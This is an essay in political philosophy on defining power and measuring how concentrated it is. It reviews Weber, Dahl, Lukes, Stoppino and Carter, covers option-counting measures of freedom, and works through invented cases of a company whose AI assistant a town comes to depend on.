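# Defining power and measuring its concentration over people and institutions

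## What does it mean to have power over someone?

Scholars in political science, sociology and political philosophy have never agreed on a definition of power. In its broadest sense, power is the capacity to bring about effects. Most political argument concerns a narrower sense, the ability of one person, company or government to affect what other people do or can do. Complaints that a bank or a technology company has become too powerful, or that fewer people now hold power, are claims about amounts, so assessing them requires a way to measure power.

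Theorists have proposed two broad kinds of measures of power. One kind measures how far an actor can limit or change what others do, whether that is good or bad for them. The other measures gains and losses in people's welfare. The two can give different results, for example when a company that runs an AI assistant makes its users better off but also becomes able to cut them off from things they need or sway their choices. What either kind should measure depends on what it means for one actor to have power over another.

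### Getting people to do what they otherwise would not

The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can get his way "despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. Most later writers start from this definition. Anter, in *Power and Rulership in Max Weber*, stresses that Weber's German term, *Chance*, covers anything from a very high likelihood to a tiny one, so no sharp line divides the powerful from the powerless. Power in this sense requires neither consent nor orders. Weber used a separate term, *Herrschaft* (authority or rulership), for the probability that particular people will obey a command. A big bank that can push other banks into a cartel has power over them, but it has authority only if its managers can issue instructions that the others obey as instructions.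 Technology companies rarely command their users, so most of their power over users will be power without authority.

The American political scientist Robert Dahl offered a simpler version in *The Concept of Power* (1957). A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do "something that B would not otherwise do". Dahl gives the example of a man on a street corner who commands every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but nobody would say he has power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who sends traffic left at a crossing where most of it ordinarily goes straight on does have power over the drivers. The comparison needs a baseline, which is what would happen without A, or without A's intervention. The political theorist Brian Barry used the same comparison to separate power from luck. In his terms, which *Power and Luck* (2012) quotes, luck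 is how likely you are to get what you want without trying, and decisiveness is how much trying adds to that likelihood, so the man on the corner has luck but no decisiveness.

Finding the baseline can require investigation. Dahl imagines a corporation whose president announces a series of new policies, which the top officials carry out immediately. We then learn that the head of the sales department had proposed every policy to the president beforehand. The officials do obey the president, but their obedience is poor evidence of who runs the firm.

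Whether the effect has to be intentional is less settled. Dahl was willing to call it "negative power" when a father's request that his son stay in and mow the lawn always makes the boy go swimming instead. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, thinks Dahl's own verb suggests that intention is required, because to "get" someone to do something, in ordinary English, implies a purpose. The question matters somewhat in practice, because widely used software can change people's habits without anybody at the company having planned it.

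Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, raises the more basic objection that definitions of this kind are circular. To say that A "can get" B to act is already to say that A has the power to get B to act, so the definition relies on the concept it is meant to explain. The objection seems right, but it weakens Dahl's definition much more as an account of what power is than as a test for finding power, which is the use that matters for measurement.

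### Power to, power over, and power that nobody uses

Weber and Dahl both defined "power over", an actor's ability to affect what another person or body does or can do. Other theorists start from "power to", the ability to bring about outcomes, whether or not they involve other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* cites Thomas Hobbes, who defined a person's power as his present means of obtaining some future good, and Hannah Arendt, who defined power as the human ability to act in concert. Theorists disagree about how the two notions are related. Amy Allen and, in his later work, Steven Lukes treat "power over" as one kind of "power to", the capacity to impose one's will on others. Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg think the two meanings are too different to combine. Parietti sides with Allen and Lukes, arguing that power over someone would not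 be power at all if it were not also a power to do or obtain something.

Whoever is right, the same thing can give someone both power to act and power over other people. A farmer who buys a tractor gains the power to plough more land. If he lends it freely, his neighbours gain that power too. But if it is the only tractor in the valley, and the neighbours have sold their horses because they can always borrow it, the farmer has also gained power over them, even though they haven't lost anything yet.

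Scholars disagree about whether someone who could refuse others, but never has, still has power over them. Lukes thinks so, because he sees power as a potential that its holder may never use. Peter Morriss uses the term "exercise fallacy" for the mistake of seeing power only where someone visibly exercises it. Michel Foucault took the opposite view, that power exists only when someone puts it into action, and the political theorist Iris Marion Young agreed. Anter similarly reads Weber as tying power to action rather than possession, but Weber's wording, in which an actor need only be "in a position to" get his way, fits Lukes's view better.

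The case for counting unused power is stronger. The farmer could refuse to lend his tractor tomorrow, and his neighbours know it, so they may take his side at the village meeting without being asked. Political scientists call this the rule of anticipated reactions, which Carl Friedrich described in 1937. Baldwin recounts that Dahl revised his definition in 1976 so that A's preferences could count as what leads to the change in B's behaviour, and that Dahl thought the revision's main advantage was that it made room for this rule. But if the neighbours haven't noticed how much they depend on the tractor, the farmer's power won't show in their behaviour, and we can find it only by looking at what he could do.

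The tractor is a resource, not the power itself. Dahl calls such resources the base of an actor's power, and describes the base as inert. A president's patronage and veto don't affect a senator until the president uses them or lets it be known that he might. Anyone who counts resources must therefore infer power from them by judging what responses they could produce. The same is true of money and of the specialised chips on which AI systems run. A company with a warehouse full of chips and no customers has no power over the town next door, and a company with many customers there has little if they can move to an equally good rival in an afternoon. Chips and money are still worth counting, because they are much easier to observe than the responses of the people who might depend on them. But they are only evidence of power, and inferring power from them requires a separate argument.

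### How strongly, in what matters, and over how many

Dahl remarked that saying the President has power over Congress is not empty but not very useful either. A fuller statement gives the degree of the power (how strongly A can affect B), its scope (in which matters) and its domain (how many people A can affect). Dahl expressed degree as the difference between the probability that B acts in a certain way if A intervenes and the probability that B does so if A does not. He referred to domain in this sense as the number of respondents. In 1957 he used the word "domain" for the sources of power, but that usage did not last.

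Who is powerful can depend on scope. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by their influence on the Senate's votes between 1946 and 1954. Senators Green and Hill ranked high on foreign policy and low on tax and economic policy, while the reverse was true of Senators Millikin and Byrd. Nobody had kept records of what senators did before a vote, so the researchers inferred it from how each of them voted. As a result, a senator who merely guessed the winning side could appear influential. Still, a single ranking of "powerful senators" would have hidden the differences between policy areas. Dahl made the same objection to a well-known study of a large Southern city, in which local leaders named the people they would choose to decide on a community project, without being told what kind of project it was. Their answers suggested that there was a small group at the top, but could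 not show whether the same few people prevailed on taxes, schools and new industry.

Degree, scope and domain do not automatically combine into one number. Dahl could get ten students to turn up for a Friday afternoon examination with near certainty, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. Dahl thought that any judgment about which of them had more power would be arbitrary without a reason to treat the two relationships as comparable. Domain is difficult to compare even by itself, because influence over 49 undergraduates is hardly equivalent to influence over 49 senators. Anybody who adds up power across a population has to decide whose responses to count as alike, because the definition of power does not specify this.

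### Winning, keeping things off the agenda, and shaping what people want

Scholars debating who governed American cities also distinguished three ways of having power over people. Dahl studied the first, winning decisions, in New Haven, Connecticut. He looked at who got proposals adopted in urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and found that different people prevailed in each field. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that this method misses people who keep a matter from coming up for decision at all, since a grievance that never reaches the council leaves no vote to study. In 1974 Lukes added a third way, which is to shape what people want so that they have no grievance to raise.

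Baldwin argues that Dahl's 1957 definition already covered all three, and Lukes has since granted that it did. People whose wishes someone else has shaped may well be doing something they would not otherwise do. On Baldwin's account, the disagreement was really about method, specifically which observations would reveal power in an actual city. This is still a problem because, unlike votes, proposals that nobody dared to make leave no record, and neither do the preferences people would have had if no one had influenced them. In both cases, the investigator has to reconstruct a baseline that nobody observed.

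### Two invented cases

Two small cases let us compare different measures on the same facts. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and don't describe a real product.

A company runs an AI assistant that advises the 100 residents of a town. The company is the provider, meaning the body that controls an AI system others rely on, and any power in this example belongs to the company, not the software. An option is something a resident could do if she chose to, such as applying for a certain job or going to a certain clinic. Each option has a worth, a number for how well things go for her if she takes it. Without the assistant, each resident has 10 options, the best of which is worth 6. With the assistant, each resident still has 10 options, but its help makes one of the lesser ones worth 8.

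In the withdrawal case, the town has reorganized around the assistant. Employers take applications and clinics take bookings through it, and the older methods have lapsed. Each resident's best option is now worth 8. The company has closed none of her 10 options, but it could close 7, including the one worth 6 that she used to rely on. The best of the remaining three would be worth 3.

Steering means changing what people choose while leaving their options open. In the steering case, the company cannot close any options, but each resident follows the assistant's recommendation 80% of the time, whatever it is, and otherwise takes the option worth 6. The assistant now recommends the option worth 8, but the company could have it recommend an option worth 1 instead. This is close to Lukes's third route, but not quite the same, because what the residents want may not have changed. They may still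 want a good result and have left it to the assistant to judge which option will bring one.

In both cases the residents are better off than they would be without the assistant, and the company has done them no harm. The older definitions apply differently to the two cases. By Dahl's test, the company in the steering case already has power over the residents, because they usually do something they would not otherwise have done. Weber's test is harder to meet there, because a resident who wanted to resist could ignore the advice. In the withdrawal case, resisting would not help her, but the company's hold over her comes entirely from something it has not done. Has the company gained power over the town in each case, and would a measure of power show it?

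## Can power be defined without judging it good or bad?

In *Power: A Radical View*, first published in 1974, Lukes (2021) held that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way that goes against B's interests. Under this influential definition, the company in the two invented cases has exercised no power over the town. It has affected every resident, but each now has an option worth 8, up from a previous best of 6. Anyone who applies the definition must first decide what the residents' interests are, and Lukes thought that nobody could do so without taking a moral and political position.

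### Lukes's case that every definition carries a value judgement

Lukes started from the idea that A affects B in some way. People affect each other constantly, so a useful definition has to specify which effects are significant. Lukes chose those that go against B's interests. But "interests" is an evaluative word, because saying that a policy is in someone's interests gives a reason in its favour.

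Lukes connected different accounts of interests with different political outlooks. A liberal takes people's interests to be the wants they reveal through political activity. A reformist also counts wants that the political system has kept hidden, such as a grievance that never reached the council. A radical thinks the system may have shaped the wants themselves, and asks what people would want if they were able to choose. Two investigators could therefore agree on every event in a town's history and still disagree about whether anyone exercised power there. Lukes concluded that the concept of power is "ineradicably evaluative" and, in W. B. Gallie's phrase, "essentially contested", which means that disputes about its proper use never end. He still accepted that some accounts of power describe and explain events better than others, as *Must Radicals be Marxists?* (2009), a critical reply to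 him, acknowledges.

The radical account could let a ruler override people's wishes and claim to serve their real interests. Lukes replied that B, not A, must identify B's interests, by choosing under conditions of relative autonomy and independently of A's power. This answers the worry about paternalism but makes the definition hard to apply. To learn the residents' interests, we would have to watch them choose while free of the company's power, so we would need a way to recognise that power before we knew their interests.

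Lukes later called his definition a mistake because it left out unused power and power that advances other people's interests. He had defined domination, which he now regards as only one kind of power. But he still thinks disagreements about how to conceive of power are partly moral and political.

### Neutral definitions

Lukes's opponents offer non-evaluative definitions of power, which we can apply without deciding whether the power is good, harmful or legitimate. The political scientist Keith Dowding has two, and *Power and Luck* quotes both. "Outcome power" is an actor's ability to bring about outcomes or help to do so. "Social power" is an actor's ability "deliberately to change the incentive structure of another actor" in order to bring about outcomes or help to do so. Dowding counts giving information, making threats and making offers as ways of changing incentives, so the company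 has social power over the residents in both invented cases. He told Zan Boag in an interview that he doesn't insist on one definition for every purpose.

In *Social Power and Negative Freedom* (2007), the political philosopher Ian Carter uses a definition by the Italian theorist Mario Stoppino. As Carter presents it, A has power over B if A modifies, or could modify, B's conduct in A's interests, while B's conduct remains at least minimally voluntary. The definition is neutral if A's interests are simply what A wants, since that is a fact about A. But Stoppino also includes cases in which A benefits without intending anything, and there an investigator might have to judge what is good for A, which would raise Lukes's problem again, this time about A. For measurement, it seems better to drop "in A's interests", because B's position is the same whoever benefits.

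Pansardi (2016), in *Democracy, domination and the distribution of power*, treats power as value-free because its holder may benefit or harm the people subject to it. She defines even domination neutrally. Drawing partly on Stoppino, she holds that A dominates B when A has all the resources that matter to B and B has nothing to offer in exchange. Less unequal relationships lie on a scale between domination and an equal balance of power, so domination differs from other power only in degree.

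Pansardi gives two reasons for leaving harm out of the definition. First, the test is whether A could harm B at will, which can be true even if A never does. Second, a definition based on harm requires a theory of which interests count. For example, a law that makes corporations pollute less may reduce their shareholders' expected profits, yet few people would say that the parliament dominates the shareholders.

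Felix Oppenheim, an earlier advocate of neutral political concepts, took the same approach to freedom. According to Carter, Oppenheim defined an unfree action as one that a person performs out of fear of a sanction. Someone who pays a fair tax only because she fears a fine acts unfreely in this sense, and so does a dissident who keeps quiet for fear of prison. We can establish that both act unfreely without asking whether either sanction is just.

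### What neutrality is supposed to gain

One argument for neutrality, which Carter attributes to Oppenheim, Hillel Steiner and Matthew Kramer, is that we understand disagreements about the value of freedom best if we first agree on who is free. The same argument applies to power. Suppose one member of the town council admires the company and another distrusts it. On Lukes's original definition, they would probably disagree about whether the company exercises any power. On a neutral definition, they can agree that it could close 7 of each resident's 10 options, and then argue about whether to let it keep that ability.

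Neutral definitions don't guarantee agreement, though. The political scientist Matthew Crenson studied two neighbouring cities in Indiana, East Chicago and Gary, which were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, while Gary waited until 1962. Crenson attributed the difference to Gary's strong party organisation and its domination by a single company, US Steel, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies. Lukes treats the study as a good example of how to find power that keeps an issue from being raised. Dowding thinks US Steel was lucky, because the many residents who stood to gain from clean air found it hard to organise. They disagree largely about whether a company can exercise power without deliberately doing anything, not about whether clean air was good for the people of Gary. A neutral definition can answer the question about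 power either way.

A second argument concerns circularity. Liberals often want to limit power because it reduces freedom. But Carter argues that if we define freedom as the absence of certain kinds of power, then saying that those kinds of power reduce freedom is true by definition and gives no reason to limit them. He makes this criticism of Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner, who belong to the republican tradition in political philosophy. The same problem arises if we build the loss of freedom into the definition of power. Carter notes that some republicans prefer a logical connection between power and the loss of freedom because they don't want their case against power to depend on a correlation that evidence might refute. The worry is understandable, but we can't use a case that no evidence could refute to find out whether a particular company has made anyone less free.

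The third argument is that neutral definitions make empirical work possible. Lukes denies that his approach prevents it, citing Crenson's study. The political scientist Raymond Wolfinger objected to this reply. If a theory of people's interests predicts that they will protest and they don't, either someone has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and Wolfinger saw no way to tell which. Lukes answered that the difficulty of showing that someone exercised power is no evidence that nobody did, and that the investigator should identify the mechanism that kept people quiet. He is right, but Wolfinger's objection still favours the neutral approach. Both approaches require an estimate of what people would otherwise have done, but Lukes's original definition also requires a judgement about what was good for them.

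### Stoppino's forms of power

If we define power neutrally, we need another way to distinguish its types. Stoppino classified them by what A acts on to change B's conduct, whether A hides the power relation from B, and whether A intends the effect or merely benefits from it.

| What A works on | Hidden from B | Open and intended | Open and unintended, but in A's interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alternatives B considers | – | Coercion, remuneration | Anticipated reactions |
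| B's knowledge and beliefs | Informational manipulation | Persuasion | Imitation |
| B's unconscious processes | Psychological manipulation | – | – |
| B's social environment | Situational manipulation | Conditioning | Conditioning |

Coercion is the threat of a sanction, and remuneration is the promise of a reward. Persuasion changes someone's mind through argument, whereas informational manipulation works through lies, suppressed facts or an excess of information. Stoppino's example of psychological manipulation is subliminal advertising. Conditioning works through other people, as when a couple who can't influence their rebellious son get friends or relatives to influence him.

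Stoppino's test for manipulation is factual, even though the word sounds like an accusation. In the steering case, the company would be using persuasion if it openly explained why it recommends the option worth 8. If it lied to get residents to take the option worth 1, that would be informational manipulation. Residents follow the advice 80% of the time in either case, so a measure of how strongly the company affects their behaviour would not distinguish the two. Stoppino's test does distinguish them, and we can apply it without judging which is worse.

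The withdrawal case is harder to classify. Stoppino thought that acquiring a monopoly over something B needs was a way of acting on B's social environment. Carter disagrees, because the acquisition only gives A new opportunities to impose sanctions. A then exercises power through coercion if A makes a threat, or through anticipated reactions if B complies without one. Carter's account seems to better describe a company that has become a town's main route to jobs and clinics, since the company hasn't coerced anyone but now has the means to do so.

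Stoppino also distinguishes power from violence. If A holds a gun to B's head and tells him to leave the room, B still decides to walk out, so A has exercised power. If A pushes B through the door, B has decided nothing, and Stoppino calls this violence. Carter places violence within a wider category, preclusion, which covers anything A does that makes an action impossible for B. If the Australian government fenced off the outback, it would preclude a resident of Milan from entering without touching her, even if she had never planned to go.

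Carter uses the category of preclusion to correct Stoppino's table. Stoppino had classed brainwashing as psychological manipulation, but Carter says it is preclusion if it leaves B unable to act otherwise. Some ways of withholding information are preclusion too. In an example from Kramer, B is in a locked room that opens only with a 200-digit code. If A withholds the code, it is practically impossible for her to leave in time. If A merely tricks her into believing that an unlocked door is locked, she can still leave, so A has manipulated her without precluding anything.

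In *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, Gilabert rejects the separation of power from physical force. He argues against the philosopher Rainer Forst, who also holds that A has power over B only by affecting B's reasoning. Gilabert points out that a threat of imprisonment works only if its target believes that whoever makes it has the power to imprison her. Dictators also acquire rifles and prison cells partly to get rid of opponents, whether or not this deters anyone else. Gilabert defines agents' power over an outcome as the extent to which they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. This definition is as neutral as Stoppino's, and it includes force.

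Gilabert's broader usage suits measurement better. If the company actually closed 7 of a resident's options, Carter would call that preclusion. A measure limited to Stoppino's kind of power would omit this act, even though it makes the company's threats credible. Defining power over someone as the ability to affect what she does *or can do* covers both the threats and the closures. Stoppino's distinction is still useful for explaining how a particular actor gets what it wants.

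### Are threats and offers alike?

Steiner argued that coercion and payment work in the same way, although most people think of coercion as a more serious use of power. Both reverse a person's preference between refusing and complying, a threat by making refusal less attractive and an offer by making compliance more attractive. How likely the person is to comply depends on the size of the change.

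Carter illustrates this with a driver who wants to park in a certain space. One person threatens her with a $10 fine if she parks there, and another offers her $10,000 if she doesn't. If parking there is worth $50 to her, she would still be $40 better off parking there and paying the fine, but the offer would make her $9,950 better off going elsewhere. The offer is much more likely to change what she does, even though she would welcome the offer and not the threat.

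Steiner's argument implies that a neutral measure can't sort uses of power by whether the people subject to them are pleased. A billionaire who can pay every driver to stay off a street controls the traffic there more completely than a city that rarely collects its fines. A behavioural measure, such as Dahl's comparison of probabilities, would therefore show that the offer is more powerful than the fine.

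Threats and offers still differ in some respects. A driver who refuses the $10,000 is no worse off than before, while one who ignores the threat may lose $10. Carter thinks credible threats usually reduce a person's overall freedom and credible offers usually increase it. But a desperate person might accept an offer because she has no acceptable alternative, and she would then be acting unfreely on a definition by the philosopher Serena Olsaretti, which Carter cites.

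The distinction between threats and offers also requires a baseline, and sometimes more than one is plausible. Suppose that in the withdrawal case the company says it will keep serving a resident if she hands over her medical records. Compared with her position today, refusing would lower her best option from 8 to 3, which makes the proposal a threat. But if the company had been about to shut down anyway, she would have been left with 3 without the proposal, so the proposal improves her position and is an offer.

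### Do values return with the baseline?

The same ambiguity affects neutral measures of power, and critics can use it to argue that these measures still rely on unnoticed value judgments. If the company had never come to town, each resident would have 10 options, so closing 7 of them would be a large loss. If the company disappeared tomorrow, each resident would have 3, because the older ways of applying for jobs and booking appointments have lapsed. Against that baseline, a company that closed 7 options would have taken nothing away. One could choose between the baselines by asking what the residents are entitled to, but that is a moral question.

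Even the phrase "without A" can be ambiguous. Lukes describes two actors who each do enough to change B's course and happen to act at the same time. If we imagine only one of them gone, B behaves the same way, so neither seems to have made a difference. Lukes says that both still exercised power, but to show this we have to choose to remove both from the comparison.

Listing the options raises a similar difficulty. The political scientist Nelson Polsby objected that every event has infinitely many alternatives, so anyone who studies what did not happen must choose which omissions to count. He would accept outcomes that a significant number of people in the community wanted but did not get, but he thought it inappropriate for outsiders to pick outcomes that the community's members did not consider important. His rule avoids imposing the investigator's preferences, but it misses options that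 people no longer think of wanting, including those they might have wanted if nobody had influenced them.

The best reply is that people's values can influence which question they ask without determining the answer. One person may compare the town with its past because she worries about dependence, while another compares it with what would happen if the service suddenly shut down, because he wants to know what it now provides. Once either of them has specified the baseline and the list of options, an admirer and an opponent of the company should get the same result. A researcher can also report results for several baselines, just as a statistical office can publish one unemployment rate that includes people who have stopped looking for work and another that excludes them. The list of options doesn't have to come from the researcher's own convictions either. It could include whatever people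 do in a similar town without the assistant, much as Crenson used East Chicago to judge what might have happened in Gary.

This reply shows that Lukes's claim is too strong as a claim about definitions, because values may guide the choice of a definition without being part of its meaning. The reply works less well for a single overall score, because someone must then decide which baseline matters most and whether losing access to a clinic should count for more than losing access to a cinema. The residents' own rankings could supply the weights, but the company may have influenced them. A neutral definition lets us state these choices openly, but we still have to make them.

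### Definitions that build in legitimacy

Other writers deliberately include a judgement of legitimacy in the definition, but in opposite directions. The sociologist Talcott Parsons, whose view Lukes describes, reserved the word "power" for a generalised capacity to make people carry out binding obligations that are legitimate because they serve collective goals, so he did not count a threat without such justification as power. *A normative aspect to power* (2008) considers nearly the reverse, a definition on which someone exercises power by compelling others to act against their preferences and interests without the justification of a legitimate state. Parsons's definition attributes power to a policeman who lawfully directs traffic but not to a robber with a gun, and the 2008 definition does the opposite.

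Lukes objected that Parsons's definition makes coercion and exploitation disappear as problems of power, although the people who suffer them are no better off. The 2008 definition has a similar fault. It implies that a government with unquestioned legal authority over its citizens exercises no power over them when it lawfully compels them, so nobody using the definition could ask whether the government had acquired too much power. Both definitions are open to Gilabert's warning that people who define power narrowly often end up talking past each other.

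Building a judgement into the definition is easier to defend for a word like "domination", which most people already use as a criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) reports wide agreement among theorists that domination is a kind of "unconstrained, unjust power". Vrousalis, in *Domination as Disempowering Power*, argues that any acceptable theory of social power must distinguish in a principled way between the power of parents, doctors and teachers and that of robbers, pimps and drug-pushers. A neutral definition cannot do this by itself, because a doctor and a robber may be equally able to change what someone does, and a measure of that ability would give them the same score.

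A definition that includes legitimacy can also guide action. A rule against helping anyone gain power in the neutral sense would forbid training a doctor or electing a mayor. Limiting the rule to illegitimate power would avoid this, provided that it came with criteria for telling legitimate power from illegitimate power. People therefore need some standard of legitimacy to decide what to permit, even if they can measure power without one.

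That standard doesn't have to be part of the definition of power. Pansardi argues that we can identify a relationship of domination neutrally and then judge it by a separate moral theory, which would also let us draw the distinction Vrousalis wants. Part of what people mean by legitimacy can also be described neutrally, such as whether a court or an elected council can overrule a decision. In the withdrawal case, the company could close 7 options whether it had won the contract in a fair vote or by bribing the mayor. Measuring power separately from judging it lets the council see that even a fairly chosen company could cut residents off.

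## How can the ability to limit options be measured?

A council that wants to know how far the company could cut residents off can start by counting the options a resident has if the company leaves her alone, then counting those she would have if it closed as many as it could. Option-based measures of power make this kind of comparison. Most of the formal work behind them comes from economists and philosophers who wanted to measure how free B is, rather than how powerful A is. Carter, whose measure of freedom is one of the best known, does not feel warranted in assuming that anyone can measure overall power. But we can turn any measure of B's freedom into a measure of A's power over B by asking how far A could lower B's freedom.

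### Counting options

Economists begin with a finite list of everything a person might do. A set of options, such as S or T, is a selection from that list, and the person can choose one item from it. The expression S ≽ T means S offers at least as much freedom as T, S ≻ T means it offers more, and S ~ T means they offer the same amount. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2016) shows, in a result first published in 1990, that only one way of ranking such sets satisfies three plausible axioms.

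1. Indifference between no-choice situations: {x} ~ {y} for any options x and y. Someone with a single option has no choice, whichever option it is.
2. Strict monotonicity: {x, y} ≻ {x} for any two different options. Having two options is better than having one of them.
3. Independence: if z belongs to neither S nor T, then S ≽ T exactly when S ∪ {z} ≽ T ∪ {z}. Adding the same new option to both sets leaves their ranking unchanged.

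Together these axioms imply that S ≽ T exactly when S contains at least as many options as T. By the first axiom, all one-option sets rank equally. If we add z to both {x} and {y}, the third axiom gives {x, z} ~ {y, z}. Repeating this step lets us swap the options in a set one at a time without changing its rank, so all sets of the same size rank equally. The second axiom ranks a set of two above a set of one, and adding the same new option to both ranks a set of three above a set of two, and so on.

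For the town, the theorem implies that a resident with 10 options is freer than one with 3, whatever the options are. It doesn't measure how much freer she is. To say that closing 7 of her 10 options removes 70% of her freedom, we must also assume that each option contributes equally to it, which the axioms don't establish.

Under the first axiom, a person who has one option because the company closed nine others is as unfree as a person who has one option because she lives on a remote island. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom*, notes that this approach takes the available options as given and leaves negative freedom aside, so it ignores who removed the missing ones. Steiner's measure of freedom does take account of prevention. It is F/(F + U), where F is the number of actions a person is free to perform and U is the number that others prevent. A person with one action open scores 0.1 if others prevent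 nine and 0.5 if they prevent one. Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, thinks the first axiom is beyond serious doubt and would reject any measure that conflicts with it. We don't have to settle this to measure power, because we compare the same person's options with and without A's interference, and so count only losses that A can cause.

### Options that are nearly the same

The usual objection to counting is that it treats near-copies as separate options. Suppose one resident can only attend a job interview and another can only take a 10 o'clock appointment at the clinic. By the first axiom, they are equally free. If each can also take a 10.05 appointment at the same clinic, they are still equally free by the third axiom, although one can choose between a job interview and a doctor's appointment and the other can only choose between two times to see the same doctor. Cote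 reports that Pattanaik and Xu themselves found the counting rule absurd and later rejected some of the conditions that lead to it.

The objection is serious for a measure of power because a company could replace someone's only route to a job with a second appointment time, and the number of options would still be 10.

One fix is to sort similar options into groups and count the groups. But similarity does not divide options into clear groups. A 10 o'clock appointment is much like one at 10.05, which is much like one at 10.10, and continuing this way would put the whole day in one group. Another fix is to say that adding x to a set of options increases freedom more than adding y if x differs more from the option most like it in the set. The philosopher Martin van Hees proved, as Cote recounts, that no consistent ranking can follow this rule once there are four or more options.

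The problem appears with four shops that differ only in location, at miles 0, 1, 5 and 6 on a straight road. Suppose a resident can already reach the shops at miles 0 and 1. Adding the shop at mile 6 gives her more than adding the one at mile 5, because it is five miles from the nearest shop she can already reach, instead of four. So {0, 1, 6} ranks above {0, 1, 5}. But {0, 1, 6} ranks equally with {0, 5, 6}, because they share the shops at 0 and 6, and in each set the remaining shop is one mile from a shared one. The sets {0, 1, 5} and {0, 5, 6} also rank equally, for the same reason, since they share the shops at 0 and 5. Because {0, 1, 6} and {0, 1, 5} both rank equally with {0, 5, 6}, they must rank equally with each other, which contradicts the first ranking.

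Van Hees's result means that we can't add diversity to the count just by following the most natural intuition about it, but other measures of diversity are still possible, and economists have proposed several. Pattanaik and Xu took another approach in 1998, in which an extra option adds freedom only if some rational person could prefer it to everything already available. This keeps worthless options from raising the score, but somebody has to judge what a rational person could prefer, so the measure is less neutral than a plain count. For a study of a single town, the most practical choice is probably to group the options by hand, publish the groups, and check whether the result changes much under a different grouping.

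### How a threat limits options

A robber says "Your money or your life" and the victim hands over her purse. She could have refused, so the robber hasn't made any single act impossible, and a plain count of her options would show him having no power over her. Carter avoids this result by counting combinations of actions. For example, he says he is probably free to shoot a policeman on Tuesday, on Wednesday or on Thursday, but not on all three days, since he would be locked up after the first shooting. Someone who can do x, y and z in any combination has seven sets of actions open to her, while someone who can do only one of the three has three sets, so Carter counts the first person as freer.

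Before the robber arrived, the victim had three sets of actions open to her: keeping her money, walking away unhurt, and doing both. The threat removed the third, because he would shoot if she kept the money. Each action was still available in one of the two remaining sets. If he had snatched her purse instead, she could not have kept the money, and only the set containing walking away unhurt would have remained. Carter concludes that carrying out an act of violence generally restricts freedom more than threatening the same act.

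Carter also weights each combination by the probability that no one would prevent it. If the robber would shoot in nine cases out of ten, the combination of keeping the money and walking away counts for 0.1, and the victim has 2.1 sets instead of two. If the robber's gun is empty, she has lost no freedom by this measure, even though she hands over the purse. Carter accepts this and thinks bluffs matter little in politics, since people who never carry out their sanctions cannot control many others for long. A restricts B if A would in fact respond to B's action by preventing something else B could do, whether or not A says so. The measure therefore covers the anticipated reactions in Stoppino's classification as well as open threats.

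The same method works in the town. Suppose a resident can take any of her 10 options and can also either criticise the company in public or keep quiet, which makes 20 combinations. If the company would cut off critics, she cannot combine criticism with any of the 7 options it controls. That leaves her 13 combinations, although she can still criticise and can still take any of the 10 options. If the company closed the 7 options outright, she would lose 14 combinations and have 6 left.

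In practice the clinic's receptionist, not the company, would turn the critic away. Carter calls this an indirect restriction. An employer who dismisses someone also restricts her indirectly, because without wages she can't buy an airline ticket, and the airline's staff will stop her from boarding without one. Carter argues that whoever restricts a person indirectly can be a source of the restriction even if the one who directly imposes it acts voluntarily. The argument relies on a causal test that Kramer uses, in which A's conduct is a source of B's unfreedom if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that is sufficient to keep B out. The company's refusal and the clinic's policy of taking bookings only through the assistant both meet this test, so both contribute to the restriction. This seems right, and it matters for measurement because a provider that withdraws AI services will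 often limit people through what others do.

Carter's probabilities are a problem for our purposes, however, because they measure how much interference B should expect, which may be much less than A could impose. If there is a 20% chance that the company will close the 7 options, a resident should expect to lose 1.4 of them. If everyone trusts the company completely, the expected loss is near zero, yet the company could still close all 7 tomorrow. To measure unexercised power, we have to estimate what would happen if A chose to act, and estimate the likelihood of that choice separately. Cote takes a related approach to freedom and asks how much about the world would have to change for someone to lose an option. In the withdrawal case, a single decision by the company would be enough.

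### What counts as one action?

All of these measures require units to count. Suppose a driver signals a turn by stretching her arm out of the car window. She has moved her arm, put it through the window and signalled. According to the philosopher Alvin Goldman, she has performed several acts, one for each property of her behaviour. On this view, F and U in Steiner's ratio could be as large as we liked, because we can describe any behaviour in indefinitely many ways. Cote explains that Carter prefers Donald Davidson's theory, on which the driver has performed one act, a bodily movement, that we have described in three ways.

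This stops the number of acts from growing with the number of descriptions, but it makes consequences hard to account for. If I can start an avalanche by clapping my hands and you can't, I seem freer in this respect, although we can both make the same movement. Carter therefore weights each act by how much space and time its foreseeable consequences occupy. Firing a gun with the left hand or the right may send the same bullet along the same path, so he counts that path only once. Because space and time are infinitely divisible, he divides them into a grid of small cells to keep the number of possible movements finite. Cote questions whether Carter needs the grid, since we can measure the volume of a room without supposing that space is made of discrete units.

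Carter thinks an advantage of this method is that more varied options score higher, without any need to know what people value. Similar acts tend to produce overlapping events, so a second appointment at the same clinic would add little. But physical size is an odd guide to how much a person can do. The right to walk over a large empty field might count as more freedom than the right to enter a small clinic. Nobody could carry out the measurements either, so Carter suggests estimating freedom from the market value of what people own and can earn, adjusted for how far they can exercise various types of freedom. Cote objects that this may count the same thing twice, because many of those freedoms already include being able to use one's money.

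Kramer also measures overall freedom with a ratio, but where Steiner includes every logically possible combination of actions, Kramer includes only what a person would be able to do if nobody prevented her. If she couldn't do something anyway, she is neither free nor unfree to do it. This excludes fantastic possibilities, but it means the measure has to count the size of a person's range of actions as well as the proportion open to her. Otherwise, someone able to do only three things, and prevented from none, would score 1, while someone with 90 actions open and 10 prevented would score 0.9.

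To apply Kramer's rule to an AI assistant, we would also have to decide whether withdrawing help counts as preventing someone from acting. Suppose a resident can prepare a legal claim only with the assistant's help, and the company withdraws the assistant. We could say that the company has prevented her from filing the claim, which adds to U, or that she was never able to file it and the company has stopped helping, which doesn't.

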